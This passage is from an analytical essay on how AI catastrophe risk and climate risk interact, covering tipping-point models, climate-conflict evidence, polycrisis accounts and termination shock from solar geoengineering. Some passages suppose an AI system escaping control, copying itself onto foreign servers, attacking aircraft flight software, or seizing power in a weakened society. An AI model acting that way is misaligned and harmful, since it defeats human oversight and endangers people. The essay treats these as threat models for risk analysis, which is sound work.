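DICE accounts for tipping points by adding 1% of output to the damage at 3°C. This allowance rises smoothly with temperature and would shrink if the planet cooled, so it cannot represent an ice sheet that fails to regrow. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, replaced a similar allowance in an earlier version of DICE with three tipping points. The first raises the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 3°C to 5°C, the second halves the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the air, and the third makes damage rise with the cube of temperature instead of its square.

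Nobody in their model knows which temperature triggers each change. The planner considers every temperature up to 7.8°C equally likely, and learns that a temperature is safe by reaching it without tipping anything. If warming rises from *T*₀ to *T*₁, the chance of triggering a particular tipping point is:

*h* = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) / (7.8 − *T*₀)

This formula gives a rough estimate of the tipping risk that DICE-AI leaves out. Suppose no tipping point has occurred by 3.4°C, the warming in 2100 without the AI boom. The extra 0.8°C in the industrial-revolution scenario then has an 18% chance of triggering each one, and a 45% chance of triggering at least one of the three. The extra 0.1°C in the information-technology scenario has about a 7% chance of triggering at least one. These numbers are only illustrative because the upper limit of 7.8°C is partly a guess, but they suggest that AI-driven growth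 could matter far more for tipping points than a smooth damage equation implies.

Lemoine and Traeger found the best policy by starting with a world in which all three tipping points had already been crossed and working backwards through every combination to the present. The possibility of tipping raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from $5.70 to $11 a tonne. This increase was only 5% larger than the sum of the three tipping points' separate effects, but the difference reached 30% by 2050. In the published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), tipping points also raise the cost of delaying good policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

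Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, modelled five tipping points, with the hazard rate for each depending on which others have already occurred. For example, melting in Greenland makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely. The social cost of carbon rose from $15 to $116 a tonne. A different assumption about how much people dislike risk raised it to $36 before the model included any tipping points, and the interactions between tipping points account for only $7 of the total increase.

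Interactions between tipping points can still matter a great deal after one has been passed. Passing a tipping point usually lowers the social cost of carbon, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. But if the Greenland ice sheet tips first, the social cost of carbon jumps, because avoiding a collapse of the Atlantic circulation becomes more urgent. Averaging over all possible futures hides most of this effect.

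Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, found a smaller effect. They combined earlier studies of eight tipping points, which together raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with roughly a 10% chance of at least doubling it. Helpful and harmful interactions between the tipping points cancelled out. In *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), they agreed that the figure is probably too low because it leaves out some tipping points, some connections between them and some of the ways they do harm.

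These models disagree about how much tipping points matter, largely because nobody knows how much harm each would do. Cai and colleagues call their damage figures the most debatable part of their work. The small average effect of interactions between tipping points is also weak evidence about AI and climate change, because two ice sheets affect each other through seawater and temperature, whereas AI could affect nearly everything a society does about the climate.

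### What a model of both catastrophes would need

A model of both dangers would need a hazard rate for each. The rate for an AI catastrophe could depend on how capable AI systems are, how fast they improve and how much people spend on safety. The rate for a climate catastrophe could depend on temperature and on how well governments cope with shocks. Each rate would also need to depend on the other danger, as in the model by Cai and colleagues. For instance, a hotter and poorer world might spend less on AI safety, and better AI might help prevent a famine.

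DICE-AI treats all investment in AI as the same. The planner would need to choose between making AI more capable and making it safer, and between general and specialised systems. It would also have to be uncertain about the future. In each run of DICE-AI, the planner knows from the start whether AI will resemble information technology or an industrial revolution, so it gains nothing by waiting to learn more.

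Economists could solve such a model with Lemoine and Traeger's method. The model would have four possible situations, in which neither catastrophe has happened, only the AI one has, only the climate one has, or both have. The calculation would start with the world after both and work backwards. *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes* treats the climate half simply, as a disaster of unknown timing that suddenly lowers productivity. Other growth models already include a chance that AI causes extinction.

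A joint model would need a way to value lost lives, because a permanent percentage loss of consumption doesn't measure the harm to people who have died. It would also need to let population change in response to events. Without these changes, the modelled harm from a disaster that killed a billion people could be little greater than that from a bad recession.

Cai and colleagues based their hazard rates on a survey of climate scientists, and researchers could similarly survey experts about AI. They might ask how much 3°C of warming would change the chance of losing control of AI, or how much an AI disaster would weaken climate policy. The answers would be far less reliable than estimates for ice sheets, because they depend on decisions that governments and companies have yet to make. A model could still show which answers would change the best policy and are therefore worth investigating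 first.

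## How climate change could raise or lower the danger from AI

If climate change makes an AI catastrophe more likely, it does so mainly by changing how governments and companies behave, because higher temperatures do not make AI systems harder to control. Climate change could also make an AI catastrophe less likely by interrupting the supply of chips, water and electricity that AI developers need.

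### The argument that climate change makes AI more dangerous

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) connects climate change to AI through relations between states. Warming could cause disputes over resources such as water, or push countries to develop new technologies recklessly, and hostile countries would find it harder to agree on AI safety. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

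1. Climate damage strains states by shrinking their economies, displacing people and provoking unrest.
2. Strained states cooperate less and compete more.
3. Less cooperation leads to weaker AI safeguards or hastier deployment.
4. Therefore, climate damage makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021) developed the idea of climate change as a risk factor in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They argued that researchers had concentrated on the direct effects of heat and neglected the social systems that climate change could damage. Their main example is a loop they call a "global systems death spiral", in which warming damages ecosystems, harvests fall, and food shortages contribute to conflict. Governments in turmoil then stop protecting forests and fisheries, so the ecosystems deteriorate further.

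AI plays no part in that loop, but what Beard, Holt and colleagues wrote about nuclear war may also apply to AI. They cite a study that found 60 past incidents that could have started a nuclear war, a little less than one a year. Governments defused all of them, and climate change may matter most by making governments worse at defusing such incidents. The same could be true of incidents involving AI. Suppose an American AI system escapes and copies itself onto Chinese servers. The two governments can share what they know and shut it down if they trust each other, but if each suspects the other of an attack, the system has more time to spread.

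Beard, Holt and colleagues present the spiral as plausible but do not estimate how likely it is. Its weakest step is food, because farmers have so far raised yields much faster than warming has reduced them. The spiral would probably need a sudden shock to several harvests at once.

### How strongly climate affects conflict

Most of the evidence on whether climate damage strains states concerns violence. Researchers typically compare violence in the same place in hotter and cooler years, so lasting features such as geography cannot explain the difference. They measure heat in standard deviations, which reflect how much a place's temperature normally varies. Roughly one year in six is at least one standard deviation hotter than average.

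*Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) combined 60 studies and found that climate strongly affected conflict between groups, from riots to civil war. *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014) disputed the method. Many of the studies covered the same African countries, so they were not independent. The analysis also used only one measure of climate from each study, often the one with the strongest effect. Buhaug and colleagues repeated the analysis for civil conflicts alone, included all the main climate measures, and looked for violence in the period after each climate shock.

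Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) revised the first estimate slightly. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) then used a much larger set of studies in *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* and found an effect about half as large.

| Analysis | Type of conflict | Increase per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hsiang and colleagues, 2013 | Between groups | 14% |
| Buhaug and colleagues, 2014 | Civil conflict only | 3.5%, not distinguishable from zero |
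| Burke and colleagues, 2015 | Between groups | 11.3% |
| Burke and colleagues, 2025 | Between groups | 5% |

These are relative increases. If a country has a 5% chance of civil conflict in a given year, a 14% increase raises it to 5.7% and a 5% increase raises it to 5.25%. The true effect may be smaller still. In *Climate change and conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel expect warming to increase group conflict by 4.9% to 9.8% by 2050. They had earlier expected most places to warm by two to four standard deviations by then, which implies an increase of about 2.5% per standard deviation.

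Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, tried to settle the dispute by interviewing 11 leading researchers, including Burke and Buhaug, for six to eight hours each and then bringing them together for two days. The researchers considered only armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of conflict risk over the past century. They thought poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and recent violence all mattered much more.

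On average, the researchers thought climate had substantially increased the risk in 5% of past conflicts. They put the chance of a substantial increase at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C, assuming societies stay as they are today. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, objects that the study does not distinguish climate from climate change. A drought in 1930 would count towards the 3–20% even if emissions did not contribute to it.

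Researchers also tend to study places that are already violent. In *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, Adams, Ide and colleagues (2018) warn that this may make the link between climate and conflict seem more common than it is. Levy (2018) replies that biased selection is no reason to lower the estimate. Levy may be right about the places in the sample, but the results are a poor guide to peaceful countries.

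Individual cases also suggest caution about blaming wars on climate. In a study of 36 large disasters in conflict zones, summarised by InDepthNews, most had little or no effect on the fighting. The Joint Research Centre's *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), a review for the European Commission, finds little evidence that drought or displacement mattered much to the 2011 protests in Syria, the best-known supposed example of a climate war. Syria has that reputation because its worst drought on record preceded the uprising, but the government's brutal response did far more to turn the protests into a civil war.

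Climate damage can strain a state without causing violence. Koubi (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict*, describes how a shrinking economy reduces tax revenue and leaves the government less able to provide services. Richer countries can absorb such losses more easily. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues found that heat had a far smaller effect on conflict in African countries with higher incomes. Public programmes also help. In India, guaranteed paid work weakened the link between poor monsoon rains and rebel violence.

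The first premise is therefore fairly well supported for poor countries that depend on farming, but much less so for the United States and China, where companies build the most advanced AI.

### From unrest at home to rivalry abroad

The second premise needs evidence about relations between countries, which is much scarcer. Schmidt, Lee and Mitchell (2021), in *Climate bones of contention*, studied disputes over land, sea and rivers in Europe and the Americas between 1901 and 2001. They found that unusual or volatile weather made new disputes more likely and existing ones more likely to turn military. The Joint Research Centre has low confidence that climate change will increase the risk of war between states, and medium confidence that climate matters more for local violence than for major wars.

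Scarcity can also bring countries together. Egypt gets 90% of its fresh water from the Nile and fears that Ethiopia's new dam will leave it short in a drought, but Koubi notes that countries have often shared rivers peacefully. Researchers have studied the link between climate and cooperation much less than the link between climate and conflict (Bring and Sjoberg, *Complex climate effects on cooperation and disputes in transboundary river basins*), so they may underestimate how often scarcity leads to cooperation.

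The rivalry that matters most for AI is between the United States and China, which share no river or land border. Their disputes over Taiwan, trade and technology have little to do with rainfall. Climate change could still affect their rivalry indirectly, for example if a food crisis destabilised a country that both wanted to influence, or if melting ice led to competition over Arctic shipping and minerals. The studies of farmers and herders provide almost no evidence of how likely such effects are.

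### Whether rivalry weakens AI safeguards

The third premise, that climate damage makes governments or companies less careful with AI, is supported only by argument. Research on climate and conflict does not measure this effect, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* offers reasoning without data.

The reasoning is plausible. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes why a government might refuse to work with a rival even on safety. Joint research could make AI more powerful in general, help the rival more than the government itself, reveal secrets about other important technologies, or give hostile researchers a chance to do damage. A government that trusted its rival less would probably give these worries more weight. It might then decline to exchange test results, and each country could deploy systems with faults that the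 other had already found.

Rivals sometimes agree on safety because they fear each other. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments and signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests. AI competition can also start without climate change. Chin describes countries already racing to develop AI, with the race itself creating the tension. If governments would cut corners anyway, added strain from climate change might make little difference.

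Climate change could also lead a government to neglect AI without any foreign rivalry. After a run of floods and failed harvests, ministers might spend less time on AI legislation and move money from inspecting AI companies to rebuilding homes. This is perhaps the most believable way for climate change to raise the danger from AI in a rich country, because it requires only distraction. Researchers could study it, for example, by comparing how much regulators did before and after major disasters.

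### How large the effect could be

Ord suggested that even moderate climate change might raise the risk from AI by a tenth. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and that a breakdown in relations between the great powers would add five percentage points. To raise the risk by a tenth, to 11%, through this route, climate change would have to make such a breakdown 20 percentage points more likely.

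The conflict research gives little reason to expect so much. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimate that climate change could increase group conflict in 2050 by up to about a tenth. If it increased the chance of a breakdown by the same proportion, from 30% to 33%, the risk from AI would rise by 0.15 percentage points. Even this may be too high, since their range mostly describes violence within poorer countries. It may also be too low, since it leaves out distracted regulators and the possibility that extreme warming would do far more damage than past weather. Ord's figure could be right, but only if most of the added risk came from effects that nobody has measured.

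### Whether climate damage would come too late

A sceptic can accept all three premises and still doubt that they matter. If AI surpasses people at most work in the early 2030s, governments will make the crucial decisions about it long before the world is 2.8°C warmer. Ten more years of emissions at the present rate would add only about 0.2°C of warming. Powerful states would therefore have succeeded or failed at controlling AI before climate damage seriously weakened them.

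Societies experience weather, not average temperature, and a severe drought could arrive in any year. Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified* describes a study by Bagwell, Dee and Viens of where more than 500 conflicts began between 1950 and 2023. They found that the risk of conflict was higher during El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, but mainly in regions that El Niño makes drier. In May 2026, American and European forecasters expected an El Niño to develop by the end of the year. DW's *How climate change and food insecurity could fuel conflicts* (2026) shows rice fields in West Java cracked by an El Niño drought.

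The evidence on conflict is also a better guide to the next few years than to the end of the century. IGC's *Does climate change cause conflict* explains that researchers use unusually hot or dry years as a stand-in for lasting climate change. Such studies can suggest what a drought might do in 2028, but by 2080 people may have adapted to lasting change or been worn down by repeated shocks.

Early climate shocks could coincide with important decisions about AI, but they would not necessarily have a large effect. El Niño is a natural cycle, so climate change is responsible only for any damage it adds. Forecasters can predict El Niño months ahead, which gives governments time to prepare. The regions where El Niño most often contributes to conflict are also far from the main AI laboratories.

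If AI advances slowly, climate change has much more time to affect the danger from AI, but experts also think AI is least dangerous in that case. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate of the risk is only 2%, so if climate change raised it by a tenth, it would add just 0.2 percentage points. The exception would be a gradual loss of human control over institutions, which could continue for decades.

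### When weather interrupts chips and computing

Climate damage could also slow AI down. Chip factories need large amounts of very pure water to rinse silicon wafers, and data centres need electricity and cooling. Many of the most advanced chips come from one company, TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan.

In 2021, Taiwan had its worst drought in more than half a century, after a year in which no typhoon made landfall. The government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland and compensated rice farmers for the lost planting season. It also told factories in some cities to use less water. TSMC brought in water by lorry and kept its factories running, and its revenue grew by about a quarter that year. A litre of water earns far more in a chip factory than in a rice field, so a government that wants to protect its economy will usually supply the factory first.

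Heat has caused stoppages, but only short ones. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in Britain passed 40°C for the first time, cooling systems failed at Google's and Oracle's data centres in London. Both companies switched off some machines to prevent damage and restored service within days. The following month, drought reduced hydropower in the Chinese province of Sichuan while a heatwave increased demand for air conditioning. The provincial government ordered factories, including electronics plants, to stop work for more than a week.

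None of these events noticeably slowed AI worldwide. Even a much larger disruption might delay it only briefly. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and a drought destroys a tenth of one year's production. The stock ends that year at 1.9 times its starting size instead of twice. If it then resumes doubling every year, the drought has set AI developers back by about four weeks.

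A long interruption to chip production would require damage to many factories or power systems at once, or a shortage so severe that governments could no longer favour the chip industry. By then, other parts of society would probably be in serious trouble. Moderate climate damage could therefore weaken the institutions that supervise AI while hardly affecting its development.

### Whether a slowdown would make AI safer

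A weather-related slowdown in AI development, like a deliberate one, reduces the danger only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. A chip shortage makes that harder because safety researchers need chips too. A company short of computing power might reserve it for products that earn money, then shorten its safety tests to make up for lost time.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on which countries it hits. A heatwave that shut down data centres in only one country could put it behind a rival, and it might then hurry to catch up. A shortage of Taiwanese chips would affect both the United States and China, but could make each more anxious to control the supply. Shortages can also lead to more production later. After a worldwide chip shortage that began during the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States committed about $52 billion to its own chip industry.

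If a drought interrupted AI development, a laboratory could not easily plan a six-month safety project around the stoppage, because nobody would know when the rain would return. Its competitors would also have every reason to start again as soon as they could. An agreed pause would at least allow governments to decide in advance which systems to stop and what researchers should learn before work resumes.

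## Shared causes, chains of crises and double catastrophes

Competition is one reason an AI company would hurry back to work after a drought. It also keeps coal plants open and makes governments reluctant to tax fuel. If the same pressures drive the risks from AI and climate change, those risks could rise together even if neither affected the other. The two could also be part of a longer chain of crises, each leaving society less able to cope with the next.

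### Causes that both risks share

Arnscheidt and colleagues trace the dangers of AI and climate change partly to organisations that profit from activities whose harm falls mostly on others. Seventy-eight companies and state-owned fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide emissions to date, and a handful of companies lead the development of AI. Governments could make these activities less profitable, but politicians gain little from preparing for disasters that have never happened and may come after they leave office. Each government also worries that strict rules will drive business abroad, and no international body can make them all act together.

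Suppose an AI company can save $10 million by skipping a month of safety tests, but skipping them adds $500 million to the expected harm worldwide. If the company would pay for only $5 million of that harm, skipping the tests is profitable. The owner of a coal plant faces the same kind of choice. Competition makes caution even harder, because a company that runs the tests may lose customers to one that doesn't.

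These shared causes do not affect both risks equally. Rivalry speeds up AI directly because the leading country may gain a military advantage, but no country gains by being the first to emit. Rivalry can even reduce emissions when countries compete to sell solar panels and batteries. Better relations between the great powers might therefore reduce the risk from AI much more than the risk from climate change. Companies' incentives also differ, because AI developers would themselves suffer if they lost control of a system, whereas a coal plant's owner can expect most of the damage to happen elsewhere and later.

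A shared cause is easy to mistake for direct causation. Suppose half of all decades are tense, and a climate agreement and an AI agreement each have an 80% chance of failing in a tense decade and a 20% chance in a calm one. Neither agreement's failure affects the other. Over the long run, the AI agreement would still fail in 68% of the decades in which the climate agreement failed, and in only 32% of the others. An observer might conclude that the climate agreement's failure causes the AI agreement to fail. But in tense decades alone, the AI agreement would fail 80% of the time whether or not the climate agreement did.

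Researchers can therefore test for direct causation by comparing cases in which the shared cause is equally strong. They can also look for events that the shared cause could not have produced, such as droughts, which trade rivalry does not cause. A drop in AI inspections after a drought would be evidence that climate damage weakens oversight. A fall in the price of solar panels would be a worse test, because cheap electricity also helps AI companies directly. Both approaches require comparing countries or companies, because there is only one world to study and advanced AI is only a few years old.

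### How one crisis feeds another

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact to do more harm than they would separately. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the term in 1999, and it became widely used around 2022. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's electric-car battery industry, uses the word to make a specific claim about how crises relate, rather than to describe hard times in general.

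The study draws on an account by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, in which a crisis begins when a sudden trigger meets a slow-building stress and pushes a system out of its normal balance. In the 2008 financial crisis, for example, years of risky mortgage lending were the stress and the failure of the bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger. Crises then spread between systems in three ways. Heat can strain farms and power grids at the same time. A failed harvest can set off other crises, such as riots in cities that depend on imported grain. And a crisis can feed back on its own causes, for instance if a government calms the riots by subsidising petrol, which adds to emissions.

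AI could be involved at any of these points. For example, power companies in several countries might come to rely on the same AI system to balance supply and demand. A record heatwave could then raise demand beyond anything in the system's training data, causing it to make the same mistake on every grid at once. The operators could have managed the heat with working software, and the fault might have gone unnoticed in a mild summer. AI and climate change compound in this case because the harm depends on both.

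Close connections between countries can also prevent crises. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite a thought experiment in which someone ties together 100 ladders that are leaning against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if one does, they all do. Similarly, a country with a poor harvest can usually import food, but trade helps little if harvests fail in all the main exporting countries.

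### How AI could cause a polycrisis

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies the idea to existential catastrophe. The argument assumes that power remains spread among many human institutions, that AI changes society slowly enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues its goals without limit. It therefore starts from a world in which AI has not suddenly taken control. It has three premises:

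1. AI causes several distinct kinds of harm.
2. These harms interact, so that together they are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined harm is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

Good evidence already supports the first premise. Language models can help people write convincing disinformation and phishing emails, for example, and facial recognition makes mass surveillance cheaper. Other harms on Bales's list, such as widespread unemployment and AI-designed weapons, are still largely predictions.

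Bales supports the second premise by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that leaves the state less able to act. Repeated cyberattacks could use up money and staff, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people could buy protection from many harms, for instance by using private hospitals, and so have less reason to fix the public ones. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

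The third premise is the most speculative, as Bales accepts. Three possible outcomes would not require a single dramatic trigger. A small group might gain lasting control over everyone else. People might hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue poor measures of welfare, such as economic output, and be unable to take them back because anyone who stopped using AI would lose to competitors. Or an AI that could not have seized power from a healthy society might seize it from a weakened one.

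Bales deliberately excludes AI's effects on the climate from the list of harms. Climate damage would still fit the second premise, since it also uses up money and attention that governments need to deal with other dangers.

### How small harms could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligent AI takes control and eliminates humanity. An accumulative one builds up through smaller disruptions:

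1. Many different AI systems each do limited damage in one part of society.
2. The damage spreads to connected parts, for example from lost jobs to politics.
3. The disruptions make one another worse.
4. Institutions gradually lose the ability to correct mistakes and recover from shocks.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

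Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Fake recordings and articles are so common that public debate has almost broken down, criminals hijack household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents, causing blackouts that crash already unstable financial markets. Riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

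Kasirzadeh uses climate change mainly as an analogy in this argument. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does almost no harm, but the total may be very dangerous, and Kasirzadeh thinks small harms from AI could add up in the same way. Warming could also contribute directly to such a collapse, either by helping to wear institutions down or if a heatwave, rather than a cyberattack, caused the blackouts. That would link the two risks, but it would not show that the scenario was likely.

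The weakest step in the argument is from a worldwide crisis to one with no recovery. Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points out that COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is also evidence that a closely connected world can recover, because most economies were growing again within two years.

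Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that survivors of a much deeper collapse might be unable to industrialise again. The first industrial societies relied on coal and oil that were easy to reach, and people have already burned most of those deposits. On the other hand, survivors could take metal from ruined cities, which would be easier than mining it.

### Whether these accounts can be tested

Almost any disaster follows some slow-building stress and some trigger. A supporter of the accumulative account can therefore say that society's resilience had run out if it collapses, or that some resilience remained if it survives. Because the account fits both outcomes, it doesn't predict which one will happen.

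Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that the accumulative account is too complex to be useful for prediction, and replies that society really is complex, so researchers should monitor it for warning signs and test the account with simulations. This answers the complaint about difficulty, but researchers also need to know what evidence would count against the account. For example, if AI is wearing down resilience, hospitals and power companies should take increasingly long to recover from cyberattacks of similar size. If recovery times fall instead, the account is probably wrong about those systems. Even good measurements might give little warning. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that warning signs of tipping points have often been more useful for explaining past changes than for predicting new ones.

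*Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries, crises, policrisis* (2025) tries to make the idea of a polycrisis more exact. It describes crises with quantities that change over time, and defines a polycrisis as two or more crises that grow together. A table of numbers, called the interaction matrix, sets how strongly disturbances spread. If all the numbers fall towards zero, the crises become harmless. Because two crises can grow at the same time by coincidence, the case for a polycrisis depends on showing that the numbers are well above zero, and nobody has measured them for AI and climate change.

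Crises can also dampen one another. In 2020, the pandemic reduced the world's carbon dioxide emissions by about 5%, although they rebounded the following year. A financial crash that bankrupted AI companies could slow the building of data centres, which would reduce emissions and perhaps give safety researchers more time. Bales mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but sets such cases aside to study how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are, because that would require including the futures in which one crisis limits another.

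Checking each link in one proposed chain of events is a more useful test. The best-studied chain that could connect an AI disaster to a climate disaster involves a technology for cooling the planet.

### Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In its most studied form, aircraft would spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in a similar way for a year or two. A single large country could afford even a very large programme, which would cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run, according to the highest estimates cited in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018).

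The particles mask the warming that carbon dioxide causes but do not remove the gas. They fall out of the air within a few years, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without the programme. This rapid warming is called termination shock.

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how rapid warming could follow another disaster. In its scenario, governments use aircraft to spray particles into the stratosphere, which holds temperatures steady while emissions continue. A pandemic or nuclear war then kills much of the world's population and leaves nobody able to fly the aircraft. The particles fall, and the world warms by about 2°C per decade, ten times the current rate. This figure comes from earlier climate models that assumed high emissions.

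By this time, the survivors would have run out of fuel and fertiliser and would be farming by hand. A few days of extreme heat while crops are flowering can ruin a harvest. Farmers could store food in good years to survive bad ones, but the climate would be changing so fast that they might not know what to plant or have seed suited to the new conditions. Baum and colleagues think the survivors might adapt and rebuild, but they cannot rule out human extinction.

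An AI catastrophe could start the same chain of events. Someone might use AI to design the pathogen, or a faulty AI warning system might start the nuclear war. An AI that had escaped human control could also ground the aircraft directly by attacking the computers that run them.

### How fast temperatures would rebound

The speed of the rebound depends on how much warming the programme was masking. Parker and Irvine use climate simulations in which about a quarter of the eventual temperature change happens within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. Halving the masked warming therefore gives a rough estimate for the first decade:

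| Warming masked when the programme stops | Rebound in the first decade |
|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C |
| 1.3°C | 0.65°C |
| 4°C | 2°C |

In the middle row, a programme holds warming at 1.5°C in a world that would otherwise have reached 2.8°C, UNEP's projection under current policies. The rebound would be about a third as fast as in Baum and colleagues' scenario, where the programme would have to be masking about 4°C. It would still be faster than the peak rate of 0.5°C per decade that models project for a future with very high emissions. Recently emitted greenhouse gases would add some further warming.

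The rate of warming matters as well as the total, because crops, forests and people need time to adapt. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* warns that termination shock from solar radiation management (SRM) could trigger a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation or the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. If either happened, restarting the programme might not undo the damage.

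### A danger that stays hidden

*A Fate Worse Than Warming* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) uses termination shock as an example of latent risk, which is dormant under one set of conditions and active under another. A programme could run safely for fifty years while this danger grew as people emitted more carbon dioxide. Tang and Kemp found little reason to think the particles themselves would cause a global catastrophe. They were much more worried that termination shock could greatly increase deaths from some other catastrophe.

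The programme would therefore offset climate risk but compound the risk from AI, because it could make an AI disaster harder to survive, though not more likely. Without a programme, people who survived an AI disaster in 2070 would face a hotter but slowly changing climate.

Baum and colleagues turned this trade-off into a rule for deciding whether to use the particles. They counted only the permanent destruction of advanced civilisation, and assumed that a successful programme would almost eliminate the danger from warming. Let *c* be the chance that climate change alone destroys civilisation, *x* the chance of another catastrophe that stops the programme but would otherwise be survivable, and *q* the chance that the rebound then makes recovery impossible. In simplified form, the programme lowers the risk if:

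*c* > *x* × *q*

Suppose *c* is 0.1%, Ord's estimate for the direct danger from climate change this century, and *x* is 5%. The programme would then increase the risk if the rebound prevented recovery in more than one case in 50. If *c* were 1%, close to Ord's highest figure for the indirect effects of climate change, the limit would be one case in five. Nobody knows the value of *q*, so we can't yet settle the question with this rule. The rule also leaves out the millions of lives that the particles might save in futures where civilisation survives anyway. Baum and colleagues recognise that people suffering from extreme heat might not accept a small chance of extinction as a reason not to use the particles.

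### Whether people could keep the programme going

Parker and Irvine argue that termination shock is much less likely than most earlier writers assumed. It would happen only if the programme was masking at least a few tenths of a degree of warming, stopped suddenly and stayed off for a long time. If governments wanted to end the programme, they could reduce the flights gradually. A phase-out that limited the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade would take 50 years for each degree of cooling.

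An accidental stop would also leave time for repairs. About 92% of the particles would still be in the air after a month, and more than half after eight months. The oceans would take time to warm. Parker and Irvine conclude that temperatures would hardly rise if flights resumed at full strength within a few months. SRM360's online guide *What is termination shock* gives the example of an earthquake that damages some of the equipment, which people could probably repair in time.

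The programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at airfields around the world, so terrorists would struggle to destroy enough of them to stop it. Several powerful countries could also keep spare aircraft. If one country stopped flying, another could take over, and each would have a strong reason to. Baum and colleagues point out that even after the Second World War, the United States had enough industry to have continued such a programme.

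This is a convincing reply to the claim that any interruption would be disastrous, but it does not remove the danger of a double catastrophe. Parker and Irvine make an exception for the most extreme catastrophes, which are the ones Baum and colleagues describe. Having a few months to respond would help little if most of the pilots and engineers were dead. Tang and Kemp also cite a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, which could cut off electricity in many places for months or years, with less than a day's warning.

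AI could also defeat some of the safeguards. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once. Spare aircraft in five countries would be little protection if they all used the same flight software. An AI that had escaped control could keep attacking while engineers tried to restart the flights, whereas an earthquake is soon over. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping some aircraft that crews can fly without a network connection. Aircraft that fly themselves might help, though, by continuing the programme after a pandemic had killed the crews.

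Termination shock is not yet possible, because no programme is masking a significant amount of warming. By September 2025, researchers had run only a few small experiments, and Baum and colleagues expect a full programme to take roughly ten years to develop and deploy. An AI catastrophe in the early 2030s could therefore not cause a termination shock. If flights began in 2036 and only cancelled out new warming of 0.2°C per decade, the programme would not be masking 0.4°C until about 2056. The danger could grow much faster if governments waited until the 2040s and then used the particles to lower temperatures quickly, because the programme would be masking a large amount of warming within a few years.

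## How one catastrophe changes the value of preventing the other

Even if neither catastrophe causes the other, the danger from AI can change how much it is worth spending to prevent a climate disaster. If an AI disaster left survivors poorer, they would find it harder to cope with failed harvests, so preventing those failures would be worth more. The chance that AI kills everyone has the opposite effect, because preventing climate damage is worth less if people might not be alive when it would occur. Cost-benefit studies that consider climate policy in isolation leave out both effects.

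### Two disasters that each halve consumption

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) measures the benefit of preventing a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, the largest share of its consumption it would give up, now and forever, to avoid the catastrophe. In the paper's first example, people consume 1 unit today, and two catastrophes will certainly strike later unless society prevents them. Each one halves consumption, so people will later have 1 unit if society prevents both, 0.5 if it prevents one and 0.25 if it prevents neither.

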